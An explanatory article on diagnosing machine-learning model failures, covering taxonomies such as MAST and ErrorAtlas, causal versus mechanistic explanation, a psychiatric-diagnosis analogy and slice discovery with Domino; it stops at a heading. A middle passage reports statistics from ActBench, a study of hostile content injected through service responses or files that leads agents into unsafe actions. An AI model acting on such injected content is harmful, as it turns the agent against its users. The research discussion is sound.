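# Explaining machine-learning models by diagnosing their failures

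## What does it mean to explain a model by its failures?

Failure analysis in machine learning is the study of the cases a model gets wrong. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so nobody can find the reason for a mistake by reading the source code. Instead, developers and researchers collect bad outputs, sort them into kinds, look for the input or step that caused each one, and offer the results as an explanation of how the model behaves. The quality of that explanation depends on exactly what they claim and how they have checked it.

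A *failure* is any output or run that misses a stated criterion of success, whatever the reason. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) expresses this as an error E(y, x), which equals 1 if the output y is outside the set A(x) of admissible answers for the input x, and 0 if it is inside. A *failure taxonomy* is a set of named categories into which people sort failures, usually by how they look from outside, whereas a *diagnosis* is a claim about what produced one failure. *Stress* is a condition made harder, either deliberately or by circumstances, such as a longer task, altered input, conflicting instructions, or damage to the model's internal state. A *mechanistic explanation* describes the internal parts and computations of a network that produce a behaviour, and researchers test it by intervening on those parts.

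A language model produces text one token at a time. In the pipeline that Boman describes, a tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network with fixed parameters then scores every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far; the intermediate values it computes are its *activations*. A selection rule picks one token, either the highest-scoring one or a random draw in which higher-scoring tokens are more likely, and appends it to the history. The cycle repeats until the model emits an end marker or reaches a limit. An *agent* is a language model inside a loop. A surrounding program reads commands in the model's text, carries them out with tools such as a document search or a payment system, and adds the results to the history before the model continues. An agent's *trajectory* is the record of its actions and observations. Because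 of the random draw, the same agent may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. A failure is *systematic* only if it recurs on repeated attempts.

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer wants to return an $80 coffee grinder twenty days after buying it. The current policy entitles her to a full refund. An older policy, which allowed only half the price after fourteen days, is still in the folder the agent searches. The agent opens the old policy, quotes it politely and refunds $40.

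### Four claims and their tests

An analyst who writes "relied on an outdated document" beside that run may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest kind of explanation is description, which groups the run with others like it under a category with a written definition. To test the description, several people separately read the trajectory and apply the definition, and the analyst checks whether they choose the same label more often than chance would produce. In the refund case, they would have to choose "relied on an outdated document" over other labels that are also true of the run, such as "wrong amount" or "did not check the date". Error taxonomies for language models have to pass this test before anyone can use them to count errors. Passing it shows that the definition is usable, but raters can agree perfectly about a category that corresponds to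 nothing in particular inside the model.

An analyst who makes a predictive claim forecasts which new requests will fail, and the forecast has to beat a simple baseline such as the agent's overall failure rate. For the shop, the analyst would predict that requests fail more often when the search returns a superseded policy. This could be true even if the superseded policies did no harm. Suppose they remain only for discontinued products, and the agent fails because those products have no price in the database. Retrieval of a superseded policy would then predict failures very well, but deleting all of these policies would fix none of the failures.

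To support a claim of causation, someone has to change the factor that the diagnosis names, leave the rest alone and see whether the outcome changes. With the refund agent, this means restoring the run to the moment before it opened the old policy, putting the current one in its place and letting the same agent carry on, a procedure that researchers call counterfactual replay. One rerun proves little because of the random draw, so the comparison has to be between error rates. Boman calls a system sensitive to an intervention at stage j of the pipeline when the quantity

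Δj = (expected error without the intervention) − (expected error with it)

differs from zero. If the agent pays the wrong amount in nine of ten reruns with the old document and in one of ten with the new, the estimate of Δ is 0.8. A positive value shows that the intervention reduces error. It does not, Boman cautions, show that the stage is the unique root cause, since the stages interact and a change upstream alters everything downstream. Adding "check the date on every policy" to the agent's instructions might cure the refund just as well. Boman's paper offers a framework for such tests and reports no experiments, but it does show what turns a phrase like "a reasoning failure" into something that evidence could refute.

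A claim about mechanism attributes the error to a computation inside the network, located in particular activations or in a subnetwork (a *circuit*). Researchers again test the claim by intervening. They remove or replace the activity and see whether the wrong refund disappears, or whether they can induce it in a run that would otherwise go right. Boman adds that they must have identified the target independently, because a search through enough components may turn up one that happens to flip the answer. At least two mechanisms could explain the wrong refund. The network may never have registered the date at the top of the old policy, or it may have registered the date but not used it to compute the amount. The transcript would look the same in both cases, and swapping the document could correct the error in either.

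These claims don't each build on the one before. An engineer who repeatedly swaps the document and sees that the refunds are then correct has a well-supported causal claim, even without a taxonomy. A mechanistic claim does imply a causal one, because testing it requires an intervention. But neither agreement among raters nor a successful forecast is enough to establish a cause.

### Two accounts of explanation

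Philosophers of science have detailed accounts of both causal and mechanistic explanation. The interventionist account of causal explanation is chiefly the work of James Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), this account holds that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability distribution of E. The intervention must be unconfounded, meaning that it may change E only through C. A randomised experiment is the standard example. An explanation of E then combines a causal generalisation with the actual value of C. We can use these to work out how E would have differed had C been different, which is what Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

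The requirement excludes true statements about things that made no difference to the outcome. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them. Transcripts of failed runs contain many such facts. If the refund agent apologised twice before it paid, a reader may well blame the apologies, but finding out whether they mattered requires rerunning the agent without them.

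Causal generalisations also hold only within a range of conditions. Hooke's law correctly gives a spring's restoring force unless the spring is stretched too far. Similarly, the finding that the current policy yields the right refund may hold in short conversations but fail in long ones. This is a reason to test a diagnosis under more demanding conditions after confirming it in the original run.

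Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, require an explanation to do more than identify a difference-maker. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to a finish. For example, a neuron signals chemically to another by releasing transmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors and depolarise the second cell. Describing that sequence explains the signal. If a mechanism runs A → B → C and nobody can specify the activity that one of the arrows stands for, the explanation has a gap at that arrow. A drug trial leaves such a gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it can support the claim that the drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Replacing the policy document and watching the refund change is the same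 sort of trial.

Craver and his critics disagree about how much detail the arrows need. Craver regards even the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch", because it did not specify how the membrane channels work at the molecular level. Critics hold that leaving out detail can sometimes improve an explanation. Machamer and colleagues confined their analysis to neurobiology and molecular biology and left its wider application open, so applying it to artificial networks is an extension of their work.

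A list of symptoms satisfies neither account. Suppose the shop files the run under "policy misapplication", which its handbook defines as paying an amount that the policy does not allow. This label only restates the outcome. It names no separate factor that someone could change, so it can't be used to work out what would have happened otherwise, and it identifies no parts or activities between the document and the forty dollars. "Relied on an outdated document" comes closer because it names a candidate cause. Many category names sound causal in this way, and readers can easily mistake them for findings.

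An explanation that cites a cause outside the network need not compete with one that cites a mechanism inside it. Woodward (2008), in *Cause and Explanation in Psychiatry*, examines how far explanations that cite low self-esteem or parental abuse compete with those that cite neural or biochemical processes. The interventionist criterion applies to any variable that can take at least two values, so the old document and some pattern of activations can both count as causes of the same wrong refund.

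### The dispute over psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about classifying disorders by their symptoms. Since its third edition, in 1980, the field's best-known manual, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), has defined disorders as syndromes, which are groups of symptoms that occur together and vary together over time. Michael First, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, recalls in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012) that people widely assumed researchers would later find the underlying mechanisms. After thirty years of intensive work, he writes, researchers had not found one biological marker or gene useful for diagnosis. He attributes this mostly to the difficulty of the problem and partly to the categories.

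The DSM's explicit criteria made diagnosis more reliable. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, acknowledged this in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), which appeared on The Health Care Blog. He wrote that each edition had ensured that clinicians used the same terms in the same ways. But he wanted diagnoses to reflect mechanisms as well as describe symptoms, and he objected that the DSM's rested on "a consensus about clusters of clinical symptoms" and not on any laboratory measure. In the rest of medicine, he wrote, this would amount to classifying diseases by the nature of chest pain or the quality of a fever.

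His institute had begun an alternative in 2009, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). Cuthbert and Insel (2013), in *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, explain that RDoC starts from basic functions, such as the response to threat or working memory, and the neural systems that carry them out, and treats disorders as disruptions of those systems. They argue that symptom categories and mechanisms do not correspond one to one. Major depression involves disturbances in stress hormones, reward-seeking and emotion regulation, among others, while fear circuits are involved in several disorders that the DSM lists separately.

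The mismatch makes treatment less effective. Cuthbert and Insel quote drug-company scientists who estimate that a typical marketed psychiatric drug helps about half of patients, and who attribute this partly to different conditions being grouped under one name. Cuthbert and Insel contrast this with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that is highly effective in the 4% of patients who carry a particular mutation. The shop could have a similar problem. If its category includes some runs in which the network misses the date and others in which the date has no influence on the amount, a repair aimed at one problem will not fix the other.

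Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, had earlier observed that once a diagnostic concept comes into general use, people tend to assume that it is an entity of some kind and use it to explain the very symptoms that define it. They proposed that a category defined by its symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity", a region with few intermediate cases, separates it from its neighbours and from normality. They did not require a known cause. Pathologists, for example, could tell the brain tissue of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease from that of other brain diseases before anyone had conceived of the abnormal proteins behind it. On their view, a clear gap between two syndromes suggests that their causes differ, without proving it. One could infer little more than this from a clear gap between two clusters of model errors.

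The same paper contains the best defence of symptom categories. Kendell and Jablensky conclude that most psychiatric diagnoses fail the strict standard but that many are still invaluable, because they carry information about the likely course of an illness and its response to treatment. They call this utility, and it comes in degrees and varies with the setting. The bipolar diagnosis helps on an acute admission unit, where staff must decide who needs long-term medication, but may help less in a rehabilitation programme. David Kupfer, who chaired the task force for the DSM's fifth edition, answered Insel similarly. Psychiatric News' *David Kupfer, M.D., Responds to Criticism of DSM-5 by NIMH Director* (2013) quotes him calling the manual "a common language" for clinicians and the strongest system available. Insel had no replacement ready for the clinic, and Scientific American's opinion piece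 *Psychiatry in Crisis!* emphasised his admission that the data for a biomarker-based system were lacking.

The people responsible for the manual have since come to agree in part with its critics. Maria Oquendo, who chairs the committee on the manual's future, says in KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) that perhaps the most salient criticism is that the manual does not address causes. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes proposals to keep the diagnoses but also record biological markers, life circumstances and symptoms that occur across many conditions.

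The parallel is imperfect, and most of the differences make models easier to study. Cuthbert and Insel note that the brain is harder to examine directly than other organs. Researchers who have a network's parameters can record any activation, change it and run the same input again. Those who can use a model only through its public interface are closer to the psychiatrist's position.

Kendell and Jablensky also argued that syndromes are the right units for clinical trials and for studying how an illness progresses, whether or not anyone has shown them to be valid, but that research into causes may need to group patients by quite different criteria. This distinction applies well to model failures. The shop can send every "outdated document" failure to the staff who maintain the policy folder, have them delete the old file, and count how many refunds are then correct, without knowing anything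 about the network. A researcher who wants to know why the date made no difference would have to regroup the same runs, perhaps by whether the network represented the date at all.

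## How are failures sorted into categories, and can the labels be trusted?

Developers can build a failure taxonomy by reading failed runs and naming the kinds of failure they find, or by having a language model label thousands of errors and merge the labels into categories. Both methods produce defined categories and a count of the failures in each. Teams use the counts to choose what to repair and to compare models. Both uses assume that different readers would give the same failure the same label, and that a large count is caused by the model rather than by the tests or the readers.

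### Categories coded by hand

Mert Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025, and several later studies of agents have used it. A multi-agent system divides a task among several language-model agents, for instance a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. Cemri and colleagues derived 14 failure modes from 150 recorded runs of such systems and sorted them into three groups. The first group, system design, includes repeating steps without progress and failing to recognise that the task is complete. The second, misalignment between agents, includes ignoring another agent's input and going ahead without asking for clarification. The third, verification, covers stopping too early, not checking the output, and checking it but approving a wrong result.

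Three annotators independently labelled 15 of these runs, and their agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. If two raters agree on 94% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

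So people can apply MAST's definitions consistently, though the evidence is weaker for the rarer failure modes. Fifteen runs probably contain few examples of them, and a pooled kappa can be high even if the raters disagree about those modes.

For larger collections, Cemri and colleagues use a language model as a judge to label failures. Such judges can agree with each other less than people do. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had people and language models score the severity of factual errors on the same nine-point scale. Pairs of human raters reached a weighted kappa of about 0.65, while pairs of language-model judges reached 0.37. The human sample was far smaller and deliberately covered every level of severity, which may account for part of the gap. The judges were also harsher. In a manual audit, a third of their scores of 2.0, the middle of the scale, were too high, compared with 14% for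 the human raters.

The categories also depend on which systems the coders studied. MAST comes from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a taxonomy for agents that each hold private information, and its categories match MAST's only approximately. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history and step repetition, have no counterpart because they require a shared process. Someone who applied MAST to agents without a shared process would count zero failures in those modes, however good or bad the agents were.

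### Categories generated by a language model

Hand coding is slow, and MAST is based on 150 runs. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) automates the work for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Its method, ErrorMap, sorts a model's wrong answers by what went wrong in the answer, whereas slice discovery looks for kinds of input on which a model fails.

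Suppose a benchmark asks how many minutes a 240-litre tank takes to drain to one quarter at 15 litres a minute, and requires the unit in the answer. The model writes that a quarter of 240 is 60, that the tank must therefore lose 170 litres, and that the answer is 11.3. (The tank must lose 180 litres, which takes 12 minutes.)

ErrorMap first analyses each wrong answer separately. An analyst model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers that other models gave to the same question. The correct answers help because a reference is often just a final result, such as "12 minutes", with no working to compare against. The analyst lists the criteria a good solution must meet, which in the "12 minutes" example would be finding a quarter of the volume, subtracting, dividing and stating the unit. For each criterion, it records whether and how well the wrong answer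 meets it, and quotes the relevant passage. It then identifies the *first major error*, describes it in a few sentences and gives it a short label, such as "subtraction error".

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first major error because an early mistake often spoils the steps that follow. The rule also gives each failure a single label, so the category shares add up to 100%. But it discards information about other errors. The answer about the tank also lacks a unit, and a grader who required one would reject it even if the subtraction were corrected. Correcting the first major error therefore doesn't always turn a failure into a success, whereas several studies of agents define the decisive step in a run as the one whose correction would do so.

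In the next stage, a language model reads a batch of the short labels, along with how often each occurs, and proposes categories with descriptions. It revises the categories as it reads further batches, then checks them for ambiguity and coherence in a final review. Next, it assigns every label to the category that fits best. The procedure can be repeated inside a category to produce subcategories. Because the grouping uses only the labels, two failures labeled as subtraction errors end up together even if one model misread a number in the question and the other subtracted badly.

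Ashury-Tahan and colleagues created the ErrorAtlas taxonomy by running this procedure on 83 models and 35 datasets, with subjects including general knowledge, medicine, tables, programming and software tool use. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and obtained 17 categories. The most common is "Logical Reasoning Error", followed by "Missing Required Element", which ranks ahead of "Computation Error" and covers answers that omit something the question asked for. They point out that researchers have paid little attention to such omissions, although they are common.

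They also examined MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA, three benchmarks with a reputation for difficult reasoning. They judged that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and looked more like technical slips, such as miscalculations, omissions and miscounts. A low score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

The percentage of failures that count as reasoning errors depends on how the category is defined. ErrorAtlas includes faulty derivations under "Computation Error" and omitted cases in combinatorial reasoning under "Counting/Enumeration Error", though many mathematicians would call both reasoning errors. MMLU-Pro had earlier sorted GPT-4o's mistakes by hand, attributing 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation, which leaves 61% outside the reasoning category. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution for the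 same model, which is good evidence that it can approximate human labeling.

### What the validation of ErrorAtlas measures

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorAtlas covers 95.2% of the 7,049 wrong answers they analysed. The rest fitted no category, had too little information to analyse, or fell into categories too rare or uninformative to keep. But a language model wrote the categories from this same sample, so high coverage is expected. High coverage also doesn't show that the categories are informative, since a single category called "mistake" would cover every error.

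The accuracy test gave a second language model an error, its assigned label and another label drawn at random from the taxonomy, and asked which label fit better. The model chose the assigned label 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is an easier test than it may seem, because most random alternatives are obviously wrong. Nobody would mistake the subtraction error about the tank for an "Inappropriate Refusal". The difficult decisions are between neighbours, such as "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Incomplete Reasoning", or "Output Formatting Error" and "Specification Misinterpretation", whose definition also mentions incorrect formatting. Suppose each label has k neighbours that the judge cannot tell from it at all, and the judge is always right about the rest. With 16 possible alternatives, all equally likely, it would meet a neighbour k times in 16 and guess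 wrong half of those times, for an expected score of

1 − k/32.

That comes to 94% for two neighbours and 91% for three. A judge could therefore score 92% without being able to distinguish between three or four similar labels. Having the judge choose from all 17 categories would be more informative.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also rebuilt the taxonomy twice, once with a larger sample and different prompts, and once with a smaller sample and a smaller model. They compared the results manually and found broadly the same patterns, which supports their view that the categories do not depend on one particular configuration.

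All of these checks measure consistency, showing that language models describe the same errors in much the same way. Even a perfect score would not show that a label identifies the cause of an error. A model might leave the unit out of its answer because it overlooked the instruction, because a long prompt put the instruction far from the question, or because a length limit cut the answer short. "Missing Required Element" fits all three cases equally well. Telling them apart would require shortening the prompt or raising the limit and running the model again, which none of the validation tests does. The paper presents ErrorMap as a way to learn why models fail, but it describes the method more accurately when it says that the correct answers are there to help the analyst compare outputs "rather than diagnose root causes".

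### When sorting is enough to find the fault

Labels are most useful when they reveal that a failure happened outside the model. *FLARE* (Madhavan, Antonie and Scott, 2025) studied a system in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, classified texts containing election misinformation by manipulation technique. Some classifications came back as "Inconclusive", which an operator would naturally take to mean that the text was ambiguous or the model was unsure.

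Madhavan and colleagues sorted the failures among 5,400 classifications into seven categories, which separate technical breakdowns from errors of meaning. Prompts that added worked examples to the instructions (few-shot) produced 38 times as many failures as prompts with instructions alone (zero-shot), even though practitioners generally recommend adding examples. Simple parsing problems, in which the model replied but the software could not extract a classification from the reply, accounted for 70.8% of the failures.

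Unlike "reasoning error", a label like "parsing failure" is one that anyone can check directly. The parser is ordinary code, so an engineer can run it on the stored reply, watch it fail, repair it, and run it on the same reply again without using the model. The label also prevents the expensive mistake of retraining or replacing a model to fix a fault in the software around it. It does not explain why the examples made the replies harder to parse.

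*MASLab* (2025), which describes a shared codebase for running multi-agent systems, reports a case similar to the one in *FLARE*. It analyzes AgentVerse, a system that first asks a language model to list a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, AgentVerse often failed at this step and never produced an answer. These format errors made up 53% of its incorrect outputs on MMLU-Pro and 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. On a version of GPQA they made up about 22%, although the shares reported for that benchmark add up to 102%. *MASLab* chose AgentVerse because its results were an outlier, so the percentages aren't typical of multi-agent systems. But someone who saw only the MATH score could blame the model's mathematics for failures that mostly occurred before it attempted the problem.

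### Categories that also occur in successful runs

People who sort failures into categories usually read only the failures. This makes it easy to overrate a category's importance, because the same behaviour may be just as common in successes.

Suppose the shop from the previous section has records of 1,000 refund requests, 800 that its agent handled correctly and 200 that it handled wrongly. A reviewer reads the 200 failures and finds that the agent did not check the policy's date in 120 of them and relied on an outdated document in 50. The missing date check looks like the bigger problem. The reviewer then checks the 800 successes for the same two mistakes.

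| Label (invented figures) | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Failure rate with the label | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not check the date | 60% (120 of 200) | 60% (480 of 800) | 20% (120 of 600) | 20% (80 of 400) |
| Relied on an outdated document | 25% (50 of 200) | 1.25% (10 of 800) | 83% (50 of 60) | 16% (150 of 940) |

The agent skips the date check in 600 of the 1,000 runs, usually without harm because the search returns the current policy. Knowing that the agent skipped the check does not help the shop predict whether the refund was wrong. Reliance on an outdated document is less common, but runs with that label fail five times as often as runs without it. In the ten labeled runs that succeeded, the customers had returned their goods within fourteen days, when both policies grant a full refund. The reviewer could not have learned how failure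 rates compare by reading only the failures.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) quotes MAST's observation that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for both failed and successful runs, having applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones contained an incorrect verification. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. So verification failures can be frequent in successful runs, as MAST reports, and still be considerably more frequent in failed ones. Step repetition distinguished failed runs from successful ones much less well. For Gemini 3 Flash, it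 appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, and Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem.

They conclude that verification failures strongly predict task failure, but part of that association may be true by definition. They define incorrect verification as approving an erroneous output, so if an agent checks and approves a wrong final diagnosis, the run has failed and also gets the label. The label can predict task failure only if a rater can assign it before knowing how the run ended.

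Jha and colleagues use the counts to justify a redesigned agent, in which a conventional program decides what to investigate next and keeps the records, while the language model interprets one component of the system at a time. They argue that this eliminates the system-design and verification failures, which they put at 44.2% and 23.5% of the total. But the most common system-design failure is step repetition, which they also found in more than half of one model's successful runs, so preventing it might change few outcomes. The redesigned agent did perform much better, with an average sevenfold gain on a measure that rewards diagnoses the agent gets right in most of its repeated attempts. This supports the redesign as a whole, but it doesn't show which category of failure had limited the old agent's performance, because many things changed at once. Cemri and colleagues also tested design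 changes to the systems they studied and reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6%, with the same limitation.

### Shares that follow the composition of the test

A category of failure can also be large because the test gives that failure many chances to occur. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrate this with ActBench, which researchers use to study whether hostile content can lead an agent into unsafe actions. It contains 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks. Hostile content can reach the agent by various routes, such as an online service's response or a local file, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp wanted to know which route carries the attacks that succeed.

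The attack route could be classified for 266 of the task pairs. Service responses were the route in 225 of these pairs (84.6%) and carried 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks among them. Because the two shares are nearly equal, the large number of successful attacks through service responses is not evidence that agents are especially weak at handling online services.

To compare the routes more fairly, they computed an odds ratio adjusted for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack. A ratio of 1 would mean that attacks succeed equally often by either route. They obtained 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with odds of success for service responses anywhere from about a third lower to twice as high.

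Calculating a success rate for each route does not solve the problem here. A fair rate excludes runs in which the agent never saw the hostile content, so an analyst has to find the point in each run where the agent first saw it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that point in 97% of the cases involving service responses but in only 69% of the others, and the missing cases could distort the comparison in either direction. Before looking at any outcomes, they had decided not to rank the routes if fewer than three classes had enough data. Only two did, so they treat the 84.9% as a description of this collection and draw no conclusion about agents.

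The labels were not at fault. Fixed rules assigned the routes, and a language model that checked 50 cases agreed with all 50, although it could see the assigned labels while checking. Even when nobody disputes the labels, the largest category may only reflect what the test designers chose to include.

The ranking of categories in ErrorAtlas is open to the same doubt. Its sample includes roughly a tenth of the failures on every dataset, so datasets with many failures contribute more errors, and a collection with more mathematics would presumably contain more computation errors. Comparing models on identical questions avoids this problem, because the mix of questions can't explain a difference between them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared two Google models this way, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that Pro made far fewer errors of computation and incomplete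 reasoning. The comparison doesn't show what Google changed to produce the improvement.

### Category names that sound like mechanisms

Some taxonomies give their categories names that suggest mechanisms, though raters assign the categories by reading outputs. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang collected answers from 21 models with openly available parameters to 10,000 factual questions, and scored each answer for severity from 0 (correct) to 4. Three raters sorted the errors in a sample of 519 answers into the six categories of Wang's "severity mechanism taxonomy". They agreed very well, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.83. "Retrieval" errors made up 71% of the mild errors, while "fabrication" was the most common category among severe ones, at 39%. Wang concludes that the type of error changes with its severity.

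The label "retrieval" suggests that a model had stored the right date but fetched the wrong one, while "fabrication" suggests that it had nothing stored and made something up. The raters saw only the outputs, such as a wrong date or a court ruling that did not exist, and a model could produce each of these in more than one way. Their agreement shows that people recognise invented rulings when they read them, but it would be just as high if both categories had the same internal cause.

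The link between category and severity is also weaker evidence than it appears. Wang's severity scale describes its top levels, 3.5 and 4.0, as fabrication, which means confidently asserting invented information. A rater who follows the scale and judges an answer to be a fabrication has good reason to score it as severe, so the scale itself creates some association between category and severity.

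MAST's names need similar care. "Step repetition" describes behavior visible in a transcript, but "Unaware of termination conditions" makes a claim about what the agent knew. The transcript shows only that the agent continued after it should have stopped, and it may have registered the condition and ignored it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give another example from HORIZON, a study of more than 3,100 trajectories in which a language-model judge could assign the label "History Error Accumulation". The name implies that earlier mistakes caused the later failure. However, HORIZON never restarted a run from an intermediate point, so it could not compare how the agent would have performed with and without those mistakes.

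## Do groups of past failures predict where a model will fail next?

A category of past errors can help predict future ones only if someone can tell that a new input belongs to it before the model answers. Many failure labels don't allow this. ErrorMap's "subtraction error", for example, describes an answer, so nobody can apply it to a question the model hasn't attempted. A forecast needs a feature of the input that goes with a higher failure rate on new cases. Finding such a feature is harder than grouping similar errors, because an analyst can divide almost any collection of errors into groups whose members look alike, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with why the model failed.

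A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a describable feature. When nobody has recorded the relevant features, slice discovery methods search for slices on which a model does badly.

### Searching for slices with Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that were trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors typically insert to treat the condition. These models often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. If the hospital's records don't mention drains, nobody can look up the error rate for those patients.

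Domino first converts every image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It uses networks such as CLIP, which were trained on images paired with text, so a phrase also gets an embedding close to those of the images it describes.

Next, it sorts the images into slices with an "error-aware" mixture model. For an image with embedding z, correct label y and model prediction ŷ, the contribution of slice j to the image's likelihood is

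P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

Domino assumes that the embeddings in a slice follow a normal distribution around a centre, and that each label and prediction has a fixed probability within the slice. It adds up the contributions of all slices for each image and adjusts the slices to make the whole dataset as probable as possible. If γ is 0, Domino ignores the labels and predictions and groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ makes it more likely to group images with the same kind of error, such as collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy.

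Finally, Domino describes each slice with a phrase. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best match for a slice of car photographs might just be "car".

Such a method is hard to score on a real model because nobody has a complete list of the model's weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore planted slices in 1,235 test settings made from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a subclass rare, tied the correct label to an irrelevant feature, or mislabelled part of a subclass. Their method, Domino, recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs, the phrase it ranked first to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35%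 to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

The results were weaker for slices created by an irrelevant correlation, which is the chest-drain problem. On photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse on these slices than a baseline that only sorted images by their correct label and the classifier's prediction.

The scoring was also lenient in two ways that matter for forecasting. Domino returns several groups, but the score uses only the one that best matches the planted slice, so groups that correspond to no real weakness don't lower it. The score is also based on only the ten images that fit that group best, so a group could score well by containing ten typical members of a slice while missing hundreds of others.

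### What people conclude from a slice

Slice discovery is meant to end with a person looking at a group of images and stating where the model does badly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people do this correctly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on its results for five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. They used random samples of the model's errors as a baseline.

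Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, described the group on which they believed the model did badly, and marked which images fitted that description. Johnson and colleagues then searched the dataset for up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

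Of those, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for slices from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino seems to help people find real weaknesses, though the study covers one model and a small group of students.

Johnson and colleagues also checked whether coherent slices are more trustworthy, as earlier work had often assumed. They found almost no correlation (0.06, where 1 is perfect) between the number of images that fitted a description and whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. A user who can easily say what the images have in common has therefore learned little about whether the model struggles with such images.

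People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For example, all three described one slice as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, they named three different groups, each implying a different prediction about new images.

### Why a coherent group can mislead

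Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods themselves cause the problem, because a method that looks for groups with many errors may collect the failures within a topic and leave out the successes. They did not test this hypothesis directly, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 refund requests were about gifts, and the agent got 20 of those wrong. It also got 20% of all requests wrong, so gift requests were no harder than the others. A slice discovery method returns a group of 20 gift requests, 16 of which failed.

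| Requests (invented figures) | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift requests in the slice | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Other gift requests | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All gift requests | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The agent failed most of the 20 gift requests in the slice but got nearly all of the 80 outside it right. A reviewer who reads only the slice concludes that the agent can't handle gifts. If the next hundred gift requests resemble the last hundred, the forecast "gift requests fail more often" will be wrong.

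The 16 failures in the slice may still share a narrower feature that the reviewer overlooked, such as payment by gift voucher, or they may have been grouped together by luck. The shop can find out by using the method's own rule to pick out similar requests from next month's records. If well over 20% of those requests fail, the group is real and the reviewer described it too broadly. A failure rate of about 20% would mean that the original grouping was luck.

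### Collecting every example that fits

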